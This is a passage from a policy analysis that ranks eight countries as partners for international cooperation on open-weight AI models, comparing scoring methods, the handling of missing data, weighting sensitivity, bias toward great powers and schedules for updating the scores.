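| Singapore | 0: adapts foreign models | 0: no large hub | 1: hosts some data centres | 1: publishes test methods | 2: national model depends on Qwen |
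| India | 1: Sarvam's model | 0: no large hub | 1* | 1: existing laws | 2* |

Several regulatory scores draw on Schwab and colleagues, who found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had created a body to evaluate AI. Only the European Commission's AI Office could act on the results of its evaluations. Singapore and India publish testing methods and leave others to apply them, and the United Arab Emirates' main national instruments are advisory.

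The weight of each criterion depends on the aim. For common testing before release, aim (a), model capacity gets 40% because capable publishers have to act on the results. Regulatory reach, which here includes skilled testers, gets 30%, and the other three criteria get 10% each. For shared access and a jointly built model, aim (d), compute gets 40%, and model capacity and use and exposure get 30% each. Hosting and regulatory reach get no weight, since almost any partner can store the model's weights and the project doesn't restrain anyone.

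### Adding, multiplying and setting a minimum

The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For common testing, the United States gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.7.

| | Testing (a) | Shared access (d) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| China | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| EU | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| India | 1.0 | 1.3 |
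| Britain | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| UAE | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Singapore | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Taiwan | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Adding scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which sometimes produces absurd rankings. India ranks above Britain for common testing, although Britain has some of the world's best testers. The 0.4 India gets for Sarvam's model is enough to put it ahead, even though that model is probably too weak for anyone to hold back.

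To combine the scores as a product, the analyst raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a zero on any criterion with a nonzero weight makes the whole score zero. For shared access, Taiwan drops from 1.5 to zero because it has no leading model, and Britain and Singapore also drop to zero. The Emirates still score 1.3 and India 1.2. Multiplying is right when one country needs several things at once, as with the three chances that make up willingness, but wrong for a joint project, because partners can combine one country's chips with another's researchers.

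The third method sets a minimum score and ranks only the countries that meet it. If common testing requires a score of at least 2 for model capacity, only the United States, China and the EU remain, the places whose developers would have to delay a release after a failed test. Britain belongs on a separate list for writing the tests, where only the quality of its testers matters. For shared access, a minimum score of 2 for compute leaves the United States, China, the EU, Taiwan and the Emirates as possible founders.

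This is usually the best of the three methods because the analyst must state what the agreement requires. Its weakness is that a small change in a score near the cutoff has a large effect. If American exporters held back the Emirates' next shipment of chips, a cautious analyst might lower the country's compute score to 1 and remove it from the list.

None of the methods can account for how a country's value depends on which others have joined, as it did for A, B and C. For example, the EU gets a score of 2 for Mistral whether or not China and the United States are still publishing open-weight models.

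### Overlaps and missing figures

If two criteria partly measure the same thing, the ranking gives it extra weight. American companies can train leading models partly because they have the most chips, so in the shared access ranking the chips count once as compute and again, in part, as model capacity. The two criteria overlap only partly, though. Switzerland had enough compute to train Apertus but did not get a leading model, so dropping either criterion would lose information. A sensible rule is to score compute for what it adds beyond the country's own models, such as chips it could lend to partners.

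By that rule, Taiwan's 3 is too high for shared access. TSMC makes chips that foreign companies have ordered, and Taiwan's government can't hand them to a joint project. If Taiwan were scored only on the chips it could contribute, it might get a 1, and its total would fall from 1.5 to 0.7, level with Britain at the bottom. American regulatory reach raises a similar problem because much of it works through chips and hubs, which already have their own columns. This is partly why it gets a 2 and not a 3.

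Under the Montreal Protocol text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a regional organisation's ratification doesn't count in addition to its members' ratifications. To avoid double counting in the same way, a ranking that lists the Netherlands separately for compute would have to exclude ASML from the EU's score.

How missing data is handled can matter even more than the weights. Schwab and colleagues had no usable figures for Taiwan's economic and diplomatic clusters because their sources don't report on it separately. They averaged the other four clusters, including a zero for international participation, which they kept because they considered Taiwan's exclusion a real constraint. This gave Taiwan 5.07 and 13th place out of 19. Treating the zero as missing too would have raised its score to 6.76 and put it sixth. If they had instead kept that zero and also counted the two missing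 clusters as zeros, Taiwan would have scored 3.38 and come last, behind Kenya.

Giving a range is safer than filling the gap with one number. India's compute score could reasonably be anything from 0 to 2, so its total for shared access runs from 0.9 to 1.7 and its rank from seventh to fourth. A negotiator who sees that range knows to ask India about its chips before ranking it.

### Adding willingness and changing a weight

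Willingness is again a separate multiplier, with only three levels because the evidence is thin. A country gets 0.9 if it already does similar work, 0.6 if the evidence is mixed or scarce, and 0.3 if its present policy conflicts with such work.

| | Willingness (a) | Result (a) | Willingness (d) | Result (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
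| China | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Britain | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| India | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Singapore | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| UAE | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Taiwan | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The United States and China score low on testing because an American review leaves out open models and a Chinese draft gives their publishers automatic licences. For shared access, the United States gets 0.3 because it rejects global governance of AI and did not endorse the Paris statement on open-source AI. China gets 0.6 because it founded an organisation partly to share AI but is short of chips to share.

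The EU now leads both lists. For testing, the United States would overtake it only if American willingness rose above about 0.73. But the EU's lead in testing is partly misleading, because its law already requires tests. The multiplier raises a country's score for being easy to persuade, even if the country already does what is being asked. An analyst should therefore score only what a country would change by joining. For the EU, that might be accepting other governments' test results.

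Doubling the weight of regulatory reach for common testing, then rescaling the total, shows how much the weights matter. Before accounting for willingness, the United States still leads with 2.5, but the EU (2.4) passes China (2.3), and Britain (1.1) passes India (1.0). Both changes happen when the weight of regulatory reach hits five times that of hosting, up from three. Singapore also overtakes the Emirates. The top three candidates remain the same, and Taiwan stays last.

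Halving the weight given to compute for shared access also leaves the top three in place. India moves from sixth to fourth, and Taiwan drops from fourth to sixth.

Some positions in the ranking stay the same under any weighting. Before willingness is included, the United States scores at least as high as China on every criterion, so no weighting can put China ahead. China and the EU both match or beat Britain, the Emirates, Singapore and India on every criterion. Taiwan is the only one of the lower five that could pass them, and only if compute carried more than half the weight. The order among the lower five is much less stable. With willingness included, four of them score between 0.78 and 0.90 for shared access, so they are effectively tied.

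### False precision

Decimal scores can make guesses look like measurements. China leads the EU by 0.2 for common testing, but if an analyst gave China a 2 for model capacity instead of a 3, its score would fall to 2.0 and it would rank third. A margin that small is not enough reason to choose one partner over another.

Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't remove the problem, though. A minister who calls China "essential" and India "important" has also weighed the criteria, but nobody can check how. With numbers, readers can find the judgment that decides the result and argue about it. The best protection is to publish groups instead of individual ranks. Here the United States, China and the EU would form the first group for both aims, and the other five would form the second, in no particular order.

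### Favouring great powers

Every score rises with a country's resources, so large and rich countries do well. This is hard to avoid when the aim is to limit releases, because an agreement that left out the countries with the models would fail. It is a much more serious problem when the aim is to share access, because that is mainly meant to help countries with few chips, and the method gives those countries low scores for having few chips.

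The ranking for aim (d) therefore shows which countries could supply a joint project, not which should benefit from it. Beneficiaries need a separate list, beginning with the countries that have the fewest alternatives. The choice of candidates was also biased, since none of the eight is in Africa or Latin America. Kenya came last of the 19 in the composite by Schwab and colleagues, but they found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in their sample. Economic and military weight are poor indicators of which governments have useful ideas about rules.

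### Building capacity to win a seat

If having a leading open-weight model gets a country included in the cooperation, governments have a reason to build and publish one. Johnson reports that in the test ban negotiations, Japan and South Africa similarly feared that a condition naming India, Israel and Pakistan alongside the recognised nuclear powers would legitimise the three and weaken the non-proliferation treaty.

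Few governments would spend billions on a model just to join a negotiation, but a country that already has a strong closed model might publish the weights for that purpose, since doing so costs little and would bring immediate attention. The scores should therefore count what a country's developers could publish, whether or not they have done so. The United States gets its 3 partly for models that its companies keep closed, so releasing them would not raise its score.

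The test ban treaty used reactor lists that had already been published, so no country could build a reactor to get onto the list. But a fixed list goes out of date, and open-weight models change far faster than reactors. For these models, it is better to offer seats for things that governments should want more of. If a country built a first-rate testing institute to win influence, everyone would benefit.

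### Keeping the ranking current

The scores age at different speeds, so a single annual review would be too slow for some and needlessly frequent for others. These intervals seem reasonable:

| Criterion | Review at least every | Review at once if |
|---|---|---|
| Model capacity | 3 months | A new country's model joins the leaders, or a foreign company buys a leading developer |
| Hosting | 6 months | A large hub moves, closes or starts refusing models |
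| Compute | 6 months | A very large data centre opens, or chip controls change |
| Regulatory reach | 12 months | A relevant law passes, lapses or loses in court |
| Use and exposure | 12 months | A serious attack reveals a new weakness |
| Willingness | 3 months | A government delays a model, or breaks a promise |

Analysts should record the date of each score and the fact behind it, so that readers can see what would change the score. They should avoid revising scores and weights at the same time. If China fell two places after both had changed, readers could not tell whether its developers had fallen behind or the analysts had changed the weights.

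An agreement that lists the countries that must ratify it needs a way to change that list before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows parties to propose amendments only after it has entered into force, and even then a single negative vote defeats them. The parties therefore cannot amend the treaty to shorten its list of 44 required countries until all 44 have ratified. An agreement on open weights could let the governments that have ratified revise the list by a large majority after a year or two.
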